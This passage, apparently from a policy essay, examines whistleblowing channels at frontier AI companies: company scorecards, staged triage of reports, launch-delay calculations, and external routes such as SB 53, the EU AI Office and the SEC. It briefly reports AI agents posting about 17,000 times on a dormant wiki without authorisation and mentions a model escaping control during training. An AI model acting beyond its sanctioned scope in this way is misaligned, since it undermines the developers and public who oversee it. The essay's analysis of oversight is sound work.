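| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 | 8 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 6 | 3 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 |

None of the other four companies rated in summer 2026 scored above 0.5 overall.

The ranking of the top three means very little. The Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way messaging, although the Integrity Line offers it and the Institute had given the company 10 for it in the winter. Changing that 0 to 10 would add 1.25 points to OpenAI's score in the category, which has eight items, and 0.25 to its overall score. That would lift OpenAI from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google and almost level with Anthropic. The Institute also gave Google DeepMind 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although the company had chosen the option that promises this in the late 2025 survey.

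The overall score is also a weak measure of independence because the "impartial recipient" item, one of five in its category, makes up only 4% of the total. AIWI counted OpenAI's strengthening of Compliance as progress, but the company's score on this item later halved. Two careful assessors can disagree this much because the policy describes what Compliance does but not whom it answers to or who can dismiss its head.

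A more reliable finding is that all nine companies scored 0 for regularly measuring how well their channels work, for keeping a secure record of cases and for having an outsider certify the system. Some of them may do these things privately, in which case they could easily publish a few numbers.

### Ordinary discussion or formal review

OpenAI says it handles most safety concerns in ordinary discussion because judging them requires context and because people often disagree about them in good faith, so no process will satisfy everyone. In its policy, OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, OpenAI says, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong.

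There is a good case for this approach because it lets researchers keep arguing freely and it is fast. A colleague who repaired the grader can explain how in a few minutes, whereas a formal investigation might take a month to reach the same answer.

Critics reply that a company can't be trusted to decide which of its own problems deserve attention. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, said he had worked with senior executives and the board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable. That is roughly what OpenAI's policy encourages. He said the company then told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety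 organisations. OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information. On either account, the dispute was about talking to people outside the company, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats disagreement among colleagues.

The critics also point to problems that became public only after outsiders found them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. The company admitted it had not publicly disclosed the episode. This is good evidence that OpenAI was slow to tell the public. It would be evidence against the internal channels only if an employee had raised the matter without result, and nobody has reported that.

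Discussion works for a question like whether the limit should be 10 or 5, because reasonable people can weigh the same evidence differently. But whether someone properly rescored a test is a question of fact. Asking the team to discuss it gives whoever changed the number time to prepare an explanation, while a check by another team doesn't depend on anyone's good faith. OpenAI's policy divides reports into misconduct and safety concerns. The engineer's report is a safety concern that depends on a question of fact, and such reports need an independent check even when nobody has alleged misconduct.

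### Whether staff know and trust the channels

A written policy doesn't show whether staff have heard of it, whether the people who receive reports act on them, or what happens to those who make them. Meta's policy earned a middling score, but the Future of Life Institute thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the reasons were unrelated to her objection, which she disputes. They argue that the remaining employees take such a dismissal as a warning because almost no one can prove it was retaliation.

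There is little good data on trust at AI companies. AIWI does not say what percentage of insiders are unaware of their company's reporting system. Its anonymous survey, designed with Coventry University, asks staff what concerns they might raise, what would stop them and which channels they know about. Even good results would need careful interpretation, because people who already distrust their employer may be more willing to answer a campaign group's survey, and the most frightened may not answer at all.

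The companies could collect better data themselves. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous staff survey, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. But a company could meet that target if 90% of its salespeople agreed and only 30% of its safety testers did, so the people most likely to see a dangerous model might still stay silent. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and AIWI notes that the company has already shared some information about use of its channel with the evaluation organisation METR.

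Without such data, advisers to whistleblowers rely on figures from finance. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally, and the National Whistleblower Center therefore urges caution about internal channels. The figure may simply reflect how many whistleblowers report internally first. If 95% of all whistleblowers do, their risk of retaliation is the same as that of people who don't. If 75% do, as among the SEC's award winners in 2021, their risk is about six times as high, since (95/75) ÷ (5/25) is about 6.3. Nobody knows the true share. The 95% figure is a reason for the engineer to talk to her own lawyer before she reports, but it doesn't show how likely her employer is to punish her.

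A board could test part of its reporting channel without waiting for a survey by asking an outsider to file an invented report about an altered test score, then checking how long an answer took and how many people learned of the report. The directors would have to tell whoever runs the channel that such tests happen, and stop each one before anyone questioned an innocent employee. The test would show whether the channel works, but not whether a frightened employee would use it.

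## Sorting and investigating reports in stages

When a report reaches someone with no stake in the launch, they must decide how far to investigate it. An investigation is proportionate if the report is serious and credible enough to justify the burden of each step, including expense, disruption and suspicion of innocent people. Seriousness is how much harm would follow if the report were true, and credibility is how likely it is to be true on the evidence so far. Each step produces new evidence, so the company only has to decide on the next one.

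A report of serious harm can be worth investigating even if it is very unlikely to be true. Suppose a short inquiry costs $10,000. If an employee reports that a colleague has claimed $20,000 in false expenses, and the inquiry would recover all of it, the inquiry pays for itself only if the claim is at least 50% likely to be true. If she instead reports a danger, and finding it would avert $500 million of harm, the inquiry is justified even if the claim has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being true.

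An employee could exploit this by describing every grievance as a catastrophe, so the company should judge her credibility by what she saw, not by how much harm she alleges. It should also ask her for a fact it can check before spending $10,000.

### From acknowledgement to feedback

The international guide to this work is ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), usually called ISO 37002, which the International Organization for Standardization wrote for organisations of any kind to adopt voluntarily. It has four steps: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. An AI company could divide these further:

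1. Acknowledge the report, and ask the reporter for any missing details.
2. Check for conflicts of interest, so that nobody who may be involved chooses what happens next.
3. Secure the evidence by copying files and logs before anyone can change them.
4. Triage the report. In ISO's definition, this means categorising it, ranking it, taking any preliminary measures and assigning it to someone. ISO suggests considering how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
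5. Make a limited inquiry, which is a few days' work on whichever question could settle the matter fastest, preferably using records alone.
6. Carry out a full investigation, with interviews, if the inquiry leaves a serious question open.
7. Decide what to fix and whether to discipline anyone. Someone other than the investigator should do this.
8. Give feedback to the reporter, and to anyone the investigation has cleared.

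The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, has long taken concerns directly from plant workers and handled them in stages. Its *Management of Allegations* (2024) sets no minimum threshold for accepting a concern about activities the NRC regulates. A review board of at least three people then decides how much effort each concern needs. Until the board has met, staff generally don't check whether the concern is valid or discuss it with the plant's owner. This reduces the risk that a well-meaning official will alert the people under suspicion.

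The board normally meets within 30 days, but the engineer has only nine. For an immediate threat to public safety, the NRC tells staff to convene the board as soon as possible, and managers can act before it meets. An AI company needs a similar fast route. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests using CRITIC, an American intelligence system for priority messages that dates from 1959, as a model. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

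Some reports may also trigger a legal deadline for notifying authorities. According to METR, SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to notify the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will set a limit of 72 hours in place of the 15 days. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice have between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. An altered score isn't itself a critical safety incident, though it could lead to one. Whoever opens a report should check that same day whether it describes such an incident.

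OpenAI warns staff that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague. When an accusation lacks detail, the NRC board first has staff go back to the person who made it for more, and can ask trained investigators to help with the interview. A company with a two-way mailbox can message the person to ask for more detail.

Before a wrongdoing investigation, NRC staff are supposed to draft a notice naming the rule that someone may have deliberately broken. Investigators spend up to 90 days on preliminary work, and may close the case if the alleged conduct wouldn't break a rule even if it happened. An AI company can also ask which rule may have been broken. This takes little effort and will let the company close some misconduct cases before anyone is questioned. Closing a misconduct case shouldn't end the safety review, because a model can be dangerous even if nobody broke a rule.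 At the NRC, technical staff can still inspect the plant when investigators return a case without a full investigation.

The NRC's closing letters are also worth copying. When a worker has the facts right but is wrong that they show a safety problem, staff acknowledge what was true and explain why it wasn't a violation. If the engineer's colleagues did repair the grader, the company should tell her that she was right about the change and show her why it was legitimate. If the company wrote only "unsubstantiated," she would wonder whether anyone had looked. If she later finds new evidence, the company should reopen the case, as the NRC does when new information makes a concern more serious.

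### Sorting 200 reports

Suppose a company receives 200 reports, 2 of which concern something grave. At the rates in the NAVEX data, a company with 3,000 staff would receive 200 reports in about four years. The first check takes one person-day per report. It passes 90% of the grave cases and 10% of the others to a limited inquiry, which takes ten person-days per report. The inquiry passes 95% of the grave cases it receives and 5% of the others to a full investigation. That takes 100 person-days per report, and we assume it always finds the truth.

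| Stage | Grave cases | Other reports | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Limited inquiry | 1.8 | 19.8 | 216 |
| Full investigation | 1.71 | 0.99 | 270 |

The fractions are averages over many batches of 200 reports. About 2.7 reports reach a full investigation, and the stages together take 686 person-days. Investigating every report fully would take 20,000 person-days, or more than 20 full-time investigators for four years. It would also put the subjects of 198 less serious or mistaken reports through a full investigation, compared with about one such report when investigating in stages.

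But the company misses 14.5% of the grave cases, because the first check catches 90% of them and the limited inquiry catches 95% of those that remain (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855). The first check misses more than twice as many as the limited inquiry, after only a day's work.

The company can recover most of them by setting lower thresholds for grave allegations. Suppose 20 of the 200 reports allege something that would be grave if true, and both real cases are among them. For these 20, the first check passes anything that isn't plainly mistaken, so it catches 99% of the real cases and passes 30% of the others. The limited inquiry is also more lenient, catching 98% of the real cases and passing 15% of the others. The original thresholds still apply to the other 180 reports.

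| | Same thresholds for all | Lower thresholds for the 20 grave allegations | Lower thresholds for all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave cases missed | 14.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Full investigations | 2.7 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Person-days | 686 | 819 | 1,899 |

With 133 extra person-days of work, the company misses 3% of grave cases instead of 14.5%. Applying the lower thresholds to every report would take another 1,080 person-days and catch no more grave cases. But sorting reports this way works only if whoever opens them recognises a grave allegation. If the engineer writes that "the launch summary may contain an error", her report could be put with the other 180 and held to the higher thresholds.

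The detection rates here are invented, and a company would struggle to measure its own. It would learn little from rechecking dismissed reports, because the first check dismisses about 178 reports, and on average only 0.2 of them are grave. If the company rechecked a sample of 20, it would find a grave case about once in 50 attempts. It would learn more by planting made-up reports. If it planted 20 realistic grave reports and the first check passed all of them on, it could be 95% confident that the check catches at least 86% of reports like those.

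### Lessons from aviation

NASA does this kind of sorting on a much larger scale through its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports of unsafe events from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 per working day, and two analysts screen each one within five working days. Every analyst has at least ten years' experience in a relevant job, such as flying or air traffic control (NASA, 2021).

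Adding a second reader can greatly reduce the number of serious hazards missed. If each reader would notice 80% of them, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same hazard only 4% of the time. People with similar training often overlook the same things, so the gain is probably smaller.

Between 1976 and the end of 2023, NASA received about 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts, or one for every 278 reports. The alerts go to organisations that can fix the problem, since NASA has no power to do so itself. These figures show that experts can read a huge number of reports quickly, but they don't measure how many hazards the experts missed. Reports have been processed less thoroughly when money was short. In an older article, the news organisation InvestigateWest reported that NASA reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20% of them, on a budget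 that had not grown since 1997.

NASA also combines reports about the same event. An AI company should do the same, since three weak reports about one grader may together make a strong one. Patterns across a whole site can matter too. The NRC's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report* describes two reactor sites that staff chose to evaluate further because of the number of allegations there. At one of them, Saint Lucie in Florida, the NRC substantiated allegations that operations workers felt discouraged from raising concerns. But a count alone is hard to interpret. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* compares a plant with 20 allegations to a plant with none, and notes that workers at the second may simply have such low standards that they report nothing.

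Software can help with this sorting. NASA has applied machine learning to aviation safety reports for years, according to Jansen (2022), although human analysts still screen each report. An AI company could use a model to suggest which reports concern the same event. Letting the model dismiss reports, especially reports about itself, would be unwise.

Unlike the engineer's report, many aviation reports come from people describing their own mistakes. Regulators encourage this by usually waiving the fine or suspension for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and tells NASA within ten days, unless there was a crime or an accident, or the pilot had another violation in the previous five years. An AI company could make a similar promise to testers. Someone who repaired a grader and forgot to record it would then have a reason to say so before anyone else noticed.

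### When to delay a launch

A company may have to act before it knows whether a report is true. For a launch, a reasonable rule is to delay while the expected harm averted exceeds the cost of the delay:

p × H × a > C

A delay is justified if p × H × a is at least C, where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm if the company launches on schedule, a is the share of that harm the delay would avert, and C is the cost of the delay. With a 2% chance of $1 billion in harm, half of it avertable, the delay would avert an expected 0.02 × $1 billion × 0.5 = $10 million in harm. The company can therefore justify a delay costing up to $10 million, or ten days at $1 million a day.

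Ten days is an upper limit. A delay averts harm only if the company uses the time to find and fix the danger, so if a check takes two days, the company should wait two days and then recalculate. The rule justifies only another $500,000 of delay if the check lowers the probability to 0.1%, but another $150 million if it raises the probability to 30%.

The cost should include only money that the company loses. If customers subscribe a week later, most of that week's sales aren't lost. The rule applies only when the facts are uncertain. If the company knows that the score exceeds the limit it set, it has already promised to add safeguards and shouldn't use a cost estimate to avoid adding them.

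### Who estimates the numbers

An executive who wants to launch can get the answer he wants by changing any of these numbers, perhaps without realising that he is biased. The probability is the easiest to change, because nobody can look it up. If he puts it at 0.5% instead of 2%, the justified cost of delay falls from $10 million to $2.5 million.

He may also count only the small share of the harm that the company would pay for. The rule makes sense for society only if H includes harm to everyone.

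Safety staff can be biased toward delay, because people will blame them for a disaster but seldom for waiting unnecessarily. It is therefore better to divide the estimates among different groups. The finance team can estimate the cost of each day of delay, and experts outside the launch team can estimate how likely harm is and how much of it a delay would avert. The company can set a figure for the harm from each kind of danger before any report arrives, when nobody knows which launch the figure will affect.

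Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar separation for a hypothetical US government project to build highly capable AI. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and a board of technical experts would have binding authority over key decisions. A private company could easily copy the separate team, but its directors usually answer to shareholders who also profit from the launch.

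People can often agree on a decision even when they disagree about the probability of harm. The break-even probability is C ÷ (H × a). For a two-day delay costing $2 million, it is $2 million ÷ $500 million, or 0.4%. If one expert thinks the danger is 1% likely and another thinks 5%, both should support the delay. If their estimates are 0.1% and 1%, they should look for a cheap check that would narrow the gap.

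Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that capabilities become reportable well before they are dangerous enough to require a pause. The engineer's company, which requires extra safeguards for scores above 10, could also require a second team to examine any score above 5. The altered score of 6 would then have led to a check, although someone willing to falsify the score could have written 4 instead.

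### Choosing the least disruptive measure

Holding a launch is only one of several things a company can do while it checks a report.

| Measure | Who feels it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving logs | Almost nobody | Stops anyone deleting evidence |
| Repeating a test | A few testers, usually for days | Shows whether a result was right |
| Adding a second reviewer | The team, whose approvals take longer | Catches new errors, but not old ones |
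| Restricting one person's access | That person, and colleagues who notice | Prevents further tampering |
| Holding one launch | Customers and the whole product team | Prevents harm from release |
| Stopping a project | Everyone working on it | Prevents harm from training or internal use |

The company should choose the mildest measure that would prevent the harm in time. Preserving logs costs so little that the company should do it for nearly every serious allegation. Restricting one person also costs little, but it can look like a punishment, and colleagues may assume the person is guilty. If someone accused of changing scores might change more, adding a second reviewer for the whole team gives much the same protection without singling that person out.

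Stopping a project makes sense only if the danger could arise before release. Hastings-Woodhouse gives examples such as someone stealing the weights of a model in internal use, or a model escaping its developers' control during training. Delaying the launch wouldn't help in those cases. She wants both technical staff and leaders to be able to trigger an emergency pause.

### Limiting who knows

Most people who help with an inquiry don't need to see the report. For example, a tester can rescore a model's answers without knowing that anyone complained, the person copying the logs needs only a list of files, and the person deciding on the launch needs the correct score but not the reporter's name.

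According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, the NRC's review boards generally don't use the names of people who raised concerns. Inspectors can write about a problem without mentioning that anyone reported it, and they need a senior official's approval before telling a plant's owner that an inspection follows from an allegation. The NRC may still reveal a name because of an urgent safety threat, a court order or a wrongdoing investigation, and it tells people this at the start. An AI company should be equally frank about its exceptions, because an engineer who learns of them later may never report again.

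ISO's definition of "detrimental conduct" includes disclosing a whistleblower's identity and failing to take reasonable care at any step of handling a report. It also covers people wrongly believed to be whistleblowers, in our case the engineer's four colleagues.

### Fairness to the accused

The company should use a low standard of proof for precautions and a much higher one for discipline. A 2% chance of serious danger can justify delaying a launch, because the delay protects the public and ends when the check is complete. That chance is too low to justify punishing anyone, since a dismissal may ruin an innocent person's career.

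The accused should learn of the allegation and have a chance to answer it before anyone decides whether it is true. They could destroy evidence if told too early, but a long delay may waste weeks on something they could have explained in five minutes. The company can largely avoid both problems by copying the files first and then talking to the accused promptly.

Rumours can harm someone accused in a report even if the company takes no action against him. Under a 2018 American law, if a company circulates an airline worker's voluntary safety report before a committee has reviewed it, the report must carry a disclaimer, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*. AI companies could similarly mark reports as unverified. If the investigation clears someone, the company should tell him so in writing and correct any record of suspicion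 in his personnel file.

Many mistakes also call for something other than punishment. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes committees with one member each from the company, the employees' side and the FAA. They usually respond to an honest mistake with training or counselling, which should not appear in the employee's personnel file. Reckless or intentional violations and deliberate falsification don't qualify. The committee decides by consensus, meaning each member can accept the result even if it isn't their first choice. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

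This distinction suits AI testing. A tester who made a mistake while repairing a grader needs better procedures and perhaps a second reviewer, while one who invented a score should face discipline. An AI company could set up a similar committee, with a member elected by the safety staff, though it would have no specialist government inspector to break a deadlock. It could also copy the rule that when an airline declines to make a change the committee recommended, the programme's manager records the refusal and the reason for it. Having to give a written reason may make executives think harder before they overrule a safety recommendation.

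### When to bring in outside investigators

An outside investigator is worth the extra time and cost when the report accuses a senior executive or someone who normally handles reports, or when everyone who understands the evidence works on the team being investigated. An outside investigator is also worth it if the company will have to convince a regulator that it didn't investigate itself leniently.

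The NRC faces a similar choice when it decides whether to ask a plant's owner to look into an allegation. The owner can often fix a problem fastest because it has the equipment, records and staff. But unless there is an urgent threat, the NRC generally won't make the request if it would reveal who complained or compromise an investigation, or if the allegation concerns senior managers or the people who would receive the request. When it does ask, it expects the owner to explain what made the reviewers qualified and independent, and then checks parts of the answer itself.

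After a panel discussion in February 2009, the watchdog group POGO objected to the NRC's policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to the nuclear plants' owners. It wanted the NRC to refer as few as possible, except for immediate safety concerns. The 2024 version of the policy still tells staff to request information from the owner "whenever possible and appropriate". For AI companies, POGO's objection is strongest when the reported team would answer questions about its own work, and weaker when another team in the same company can check a score using saved answers.

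Hiring an outside investigator doesn't guarantee independence. ISO counts an inquiry by an outside firm on the company's behalf as an internal investigation. If the executive under suspicion chooses the firm, sets its questions and reads the draft first, the firm may be less independent than a biologist from another team. A board committee should hire the firm. The company should also sign contracts and arrange secure access before any report arrives, because nine days is little time to negotiate a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators who already work inside the company could start sooner.

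### The altered test score, day by day

On the first day, a compliance officer thanks the engineer through the private mailbox and asks where and when she saw the 14. He confirms that the inquiry involves none of the five people with access to the results and nobody who will approve the launch. He then gets copies of the records of every safety test for this launch, so that his request doesn't reveal that he is looking into the biology test. The copies include the saved answers, each version of the grader and the edit history of the summary.

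The report is serious because it concerns dangerous biology. It is also fairly credible, because the engineer saw the number herself and can say where she saw it. So it goes straight to a limited inquiry.

On the second day, a tester from another team runs both versions of the grader on the saved answers. If the old version passes 14 answers and the new one passes 6, and the repair only turned passes into fails, only eight answers are in dispute. A biologist from outside the team reads those eight, mixed with some others, without knowing how either version marked them. This could take an afternoon.

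If all eight answers are wrong, the score of 6 stands and the launch goes ahead on time. The inquiry has taken a few person-days, and nobody has had to question the team. The officer explains the result to the engineer and asks all testing teams to record future repairs and have a second person approve them.

If three of the eight are correct, the score is 9, which is under the limit. The launch can proceed, but someone should repair the grader again and find out why it was wrong. If five are correct, the score is 11, and the framework requires extra safeguards before the launch, regardless of who changed the number or why.

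Finding out who changed it, and why, may take weeks of interviews. The launch doesn't have to wait for this once the safeguards are in place, as long as nobody under suspicion tests them. The investigators should also recheck other results the same people handled.

The case is hardest when the saved answers have disappeared. The company can run the test again, but the score will vary by chance. If the model can really solve 14% of such tasks, a new run of 100 would produce a score of 10 or less about one time in six. Three runs would average 10 or less under 3% of the time, if each attempt is independent. Those runs might not finish until two days after the planned launch, at a cost of $2 million. With the answers missing and the score in doubt, few people outside the launch team would put the chance of serious danger below the break-even figure of 0.4%, so the company should wait.

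## Reporting outside the company

If the company launches without waiting, or whoever receives the engineer's report never asks for the saved answers, she can report externally. The law could let her do this on the first day or require her to tell the company first.

### Whether the company should hear first

One argument for an internal-first rule is speed. The company already has the saved answers, the grader and staff who understand both, so it can rescore the test in a day or two. An authority may need longer than that just to decide which office should handle the report. But speed doesn't help if the person who receives the report is the one who changed the score.

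Their next premise is that an internal check causes less disruption than a regulator's inquiry, which brings in lawyers, orders to preserve documents and perhaps months of interviews, even if the score of 6 was right. The argument is weaker when a report is true, because much of the expense then comes from the wrongdoing itself.

They also expect fewer leaks, because fewer people will see the information. This is a strong reason not to take a concern to the press, but a weaker reason not to take it to a regulator, since regulators handle confidential business files every day.

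These points show that telling the company first is usually sensible, but a legal requirement is justified only if many employees would otherwise skip an internal channel that would have worked. The evidence suggests that not many would. Three-quarters of the people who had received SEC awards by 2021 had reported internally first, although no rule required it. A requirement would mainly affect the minority who would rather not report internally, and many of them probably have a reason.

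One reason to report outside the company is that someone could conceal the problem by quickly deleting the saved answers the engineer's case depends on. An internal report also risks retaliation, because it can identify her to managers as a possible troublemaker before any authority has heard of her. The person who receives the report may also have a conflict of interest, for example if he approved the launch.

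If a legislature wrote exceptions for these cases, the engineer would have to decide by herself whether one applied, usually without knowing who changed the score. If a court later disagreed with her, she would lose her protection.

Requiring employees to report internally first can save investigation time, but it can also give wrongdoers a chance to destroy evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 employees have a concern and 75 would report internally first even without the rule. Of the other 25, 15 work for companies that would handle the report honestly, and 10 would be reporting to someone willing to destroy evidence. If an outside inquiry takes 30 person-days and an internal check takes 3, the rule saves 15 × 27 = 405 person-days, or $405,000 at $1,000 a day. If evidence then disappears in five of the other ten cases, the rule is worthwhile only if those missed cases do less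 than $81,000 of harm each, on average. Padded expenses might fall below that figure, but a model that helps people make weapons would not. Even if the savings were 100 times larger, the break-even figure would be only $8.1 million.

Letting employees choose between internal and external reporting may also improve internal channels. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that when employees have a good regulator to go to, companies have more reason to make their own channels safe and independent. If employees had to report internally first, a company would receive their reports however badly it treated the people who made them.

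Companies can still recommend that employees report concerns internally, and most employees would be wise to do so. But companies can't require this for every concern. OpenAI acknowledges in its policy that staff have the right to go to agencies including the SEC, the National Labor Relations Board and California's Attorney General.

### The European conditions for going public

In 2018 the European Commission proposed requiring employees, with exceptions, to report inside the company before going to an authority. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 left that requirement out. Under the directive, employees may go straight to an authority, but governments should encourage them to report internally first where the company can deal with the problem effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation.

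The Directive is stricter about public disclosure. Someone who goes to the press keeps her protection only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. She has already reported to an authority, either directly or after an internal report, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
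3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that going to an authority would bring a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

This is a reasonable compromise because the law requires more justification as the audience grows. A report to an authority reveals a secret to a few officials who must protect it, while a newspaper article permanently reveals it to everyone, including competitors and criminals.

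The first condition can take months to meet. A company has three months after acknowledging a report to give feedback, and an authority has three months, or six in justified cases, so an employee who reports to the company and then to an authority could wait about nine months. If the engineer worked in Europe and had nine days before the launch, she would have to rely on one of the other two conditions.

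If a model's true score on a test of dangerous biology were 14, that might well count as an imminent danger, because nobody can take back a model's advice once an attacker has it. But she doesn't know that 14 is the true score. Her position would be much stronger if she had asked for the saved answers and learned that someone had deleted them. Even then, going to an authority first would be safer, because she would not have to meet any of these conditions.

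### Keeping a place in the queue for 120 days

The SEC pays rewards for original information that leads to successful enforcement. An employee who reports to the company first risks losing the reward, because while she waits for an answer, a colleague may take the same information to the SEC and become the original source.

An employee who reports internally first can keep that reporting date with the SEC if she files there within 120 days. Suppose she reports internally on 1 March and a colleague goes to the SEC on 1 May. If she files by 29 June, the SEC treats her information as if it had arrived on 1 March, ahead of her colleague's. If the company investigates and gives its findings to the SEC, she can also get credit for what the company found, as long as she files within the same 120 days.

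The rule removes a penalty for reporting internally first but doesn't require it. It also gives the company a reason to act promptly, because an employee who has heard nothing by the fourth month has to file externally or lose credit for the date of her internal report. But the company may not know that this period has started, and the rule doesn't require it to finish anything within that time.

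The rule preserves her place in line for a reward but doesn't protect her job. In 2018 the Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who waits until day 119 may therefore lack that protection for almost four months, although other laws may help her. An employee who fears for her job can avoid this gap by filing with the SEC on the day she tells the company.

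The rules for directors, compliance staff and auditors come closer to requiring them to report internally first. They usually can't earn a reward for what they learn through their work until 120 days after they have alerted the company's audit committee, its top lawyer, its top compliance officer or their own supervisor. One exception is when they reasonably believe they must go to the SEC to prevent substantial financial injury to investors. The delay makes sense for people whose job is to fix problems inside the company, but it also gives the compliance officer handling the engineer's report less incentive than the engineer has to report outside the company.

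### What each authority can do with a report

| | California's Attorney General | EU AI Office | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Breaches of SB 53 and other laws, catastrophic dangers | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Fraud on investors and other breaches of securities law |
| Deadline for answering the reporter | None in SB 53 | 7 working days to acknowledge, 3 to 6 months for feedback | None for the outcome |
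| Main expertise | Law enforcement | AI regulation | Finance |
| Strongest measure | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Restricting or recalling a model, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Court orders, penalties and repayment of gains |

California's Attorney General is the obvious recipient for reports that a large frontier developer has broken its own safety framework or misled the public about it, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties in SB 53. The office also runs a general whistleblower hotline, but it passes calls on to the responsible authority, and forwarding them takes time. SB 53 doesn't give the office a team of AI testers, so the office would probably have to hire experts to decide whether someone rescored a biology test properly.

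The penalty is small for a company of this size. In the earlier example, delaying the launch cost $1 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals the cost of one day's delay. SB 53 does not authorize anyone to stop a launch. The Attorney General might ask a court for an order under California's unfair competition law, but a judge would want evidence, and collecting it could easily take more than nine days.

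The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the AI Act, opened its reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models or of certain AI systems can use it. They include employees, contractors and shareholders (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A contractor who tests models for a Californian company can therefore use the tool, although SB 53 doesn't protect him. People can submit anonymous reports with supporting documents in any EU language, and answer questions through a secure inbox.

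According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all reports made through the AI Office's channel, and they need the reporter's consent before giving third parties any information that identifies her. They can also advise someone who isn't sure she has found a breach, and refer her to a national authority if the Office can't handle the case. AIWI advised the Office on the channel's design, so it isn't a neutral source, but it acknowledges that it can't verify how these protections work in practice.

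A report goes through these steps:

1. The AI Office confirms receipt within 7 working days.
2. It tells the reporter within 14 working days whether it has the authority to handle the case.
3. It gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

If the engineer filed a report nine days before the launch, the confirmation might not arrive until launch day, and the decision about authority might come more than a week after that. These are maximum waits, and the Office could act faster on an urgent report. But it has not publicly committed to a faster route like the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for immediate threats.

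The AI Office has much stronger powers than California's Attorney General. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. These powers are weaker against a model that a company uses only inside its American offices, because the AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market.

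Since 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, even if it proves wrong. Before then, the Directive did not automatically cover these reports, and Pingen describes confidentiality as the main safeguard during that period. The change helps people who work under European law, but an engineer in San Francisco who sends a report to Brussels can't rely on the Directive if her American employer dismisses her.

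She might also have American protection if the company raised money by telling investors that its model had passed every safety test, because the altered score could then be evidence of fraud. The SEC can investigate private companies as well as listed ones. AIWI points out that insiders can report to both the AI Office and the SEC, but that the SEC has its own procedure, so a report to the AI Office doesn't count as one to the SEC. The SEC can compel people to produce emails and testify about what they told investors. It is poorly equipped to judge whether a grader was broken, and it has little reason to pursue a danger that investors knew about.

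There is little public evidence of how many people use the two channels for AI. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. The SEC, which has run its whistleblower programme since 2011, received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An AI authority could face the same problem if a few people, or their AI agents, sent it thousands of reports.

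The workload for the AI Office's three staff depends mostly on how much they investigate themselves. At the invented rates used earlier, 200 reports would require 416 person-days for first checks and limited inquiries and another 270 for full investigations. Three people work about 660 days a year in total, so they could handle the early stages but not quite all of the full investigations. They would also need colleagues with expertise in the subjects of the reports, such as biology and cybersecurity.

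AIWI's survey suggests that employees want a specialised channel even before it has a track record. One anonymous insider at a frontier company told AIWI it would help to be certain that sharing information through the channel was "authorized and appropriate". This certainty matters most to people who have signed broad confidentiality agreements.

### Reporting without giving away trade secrets

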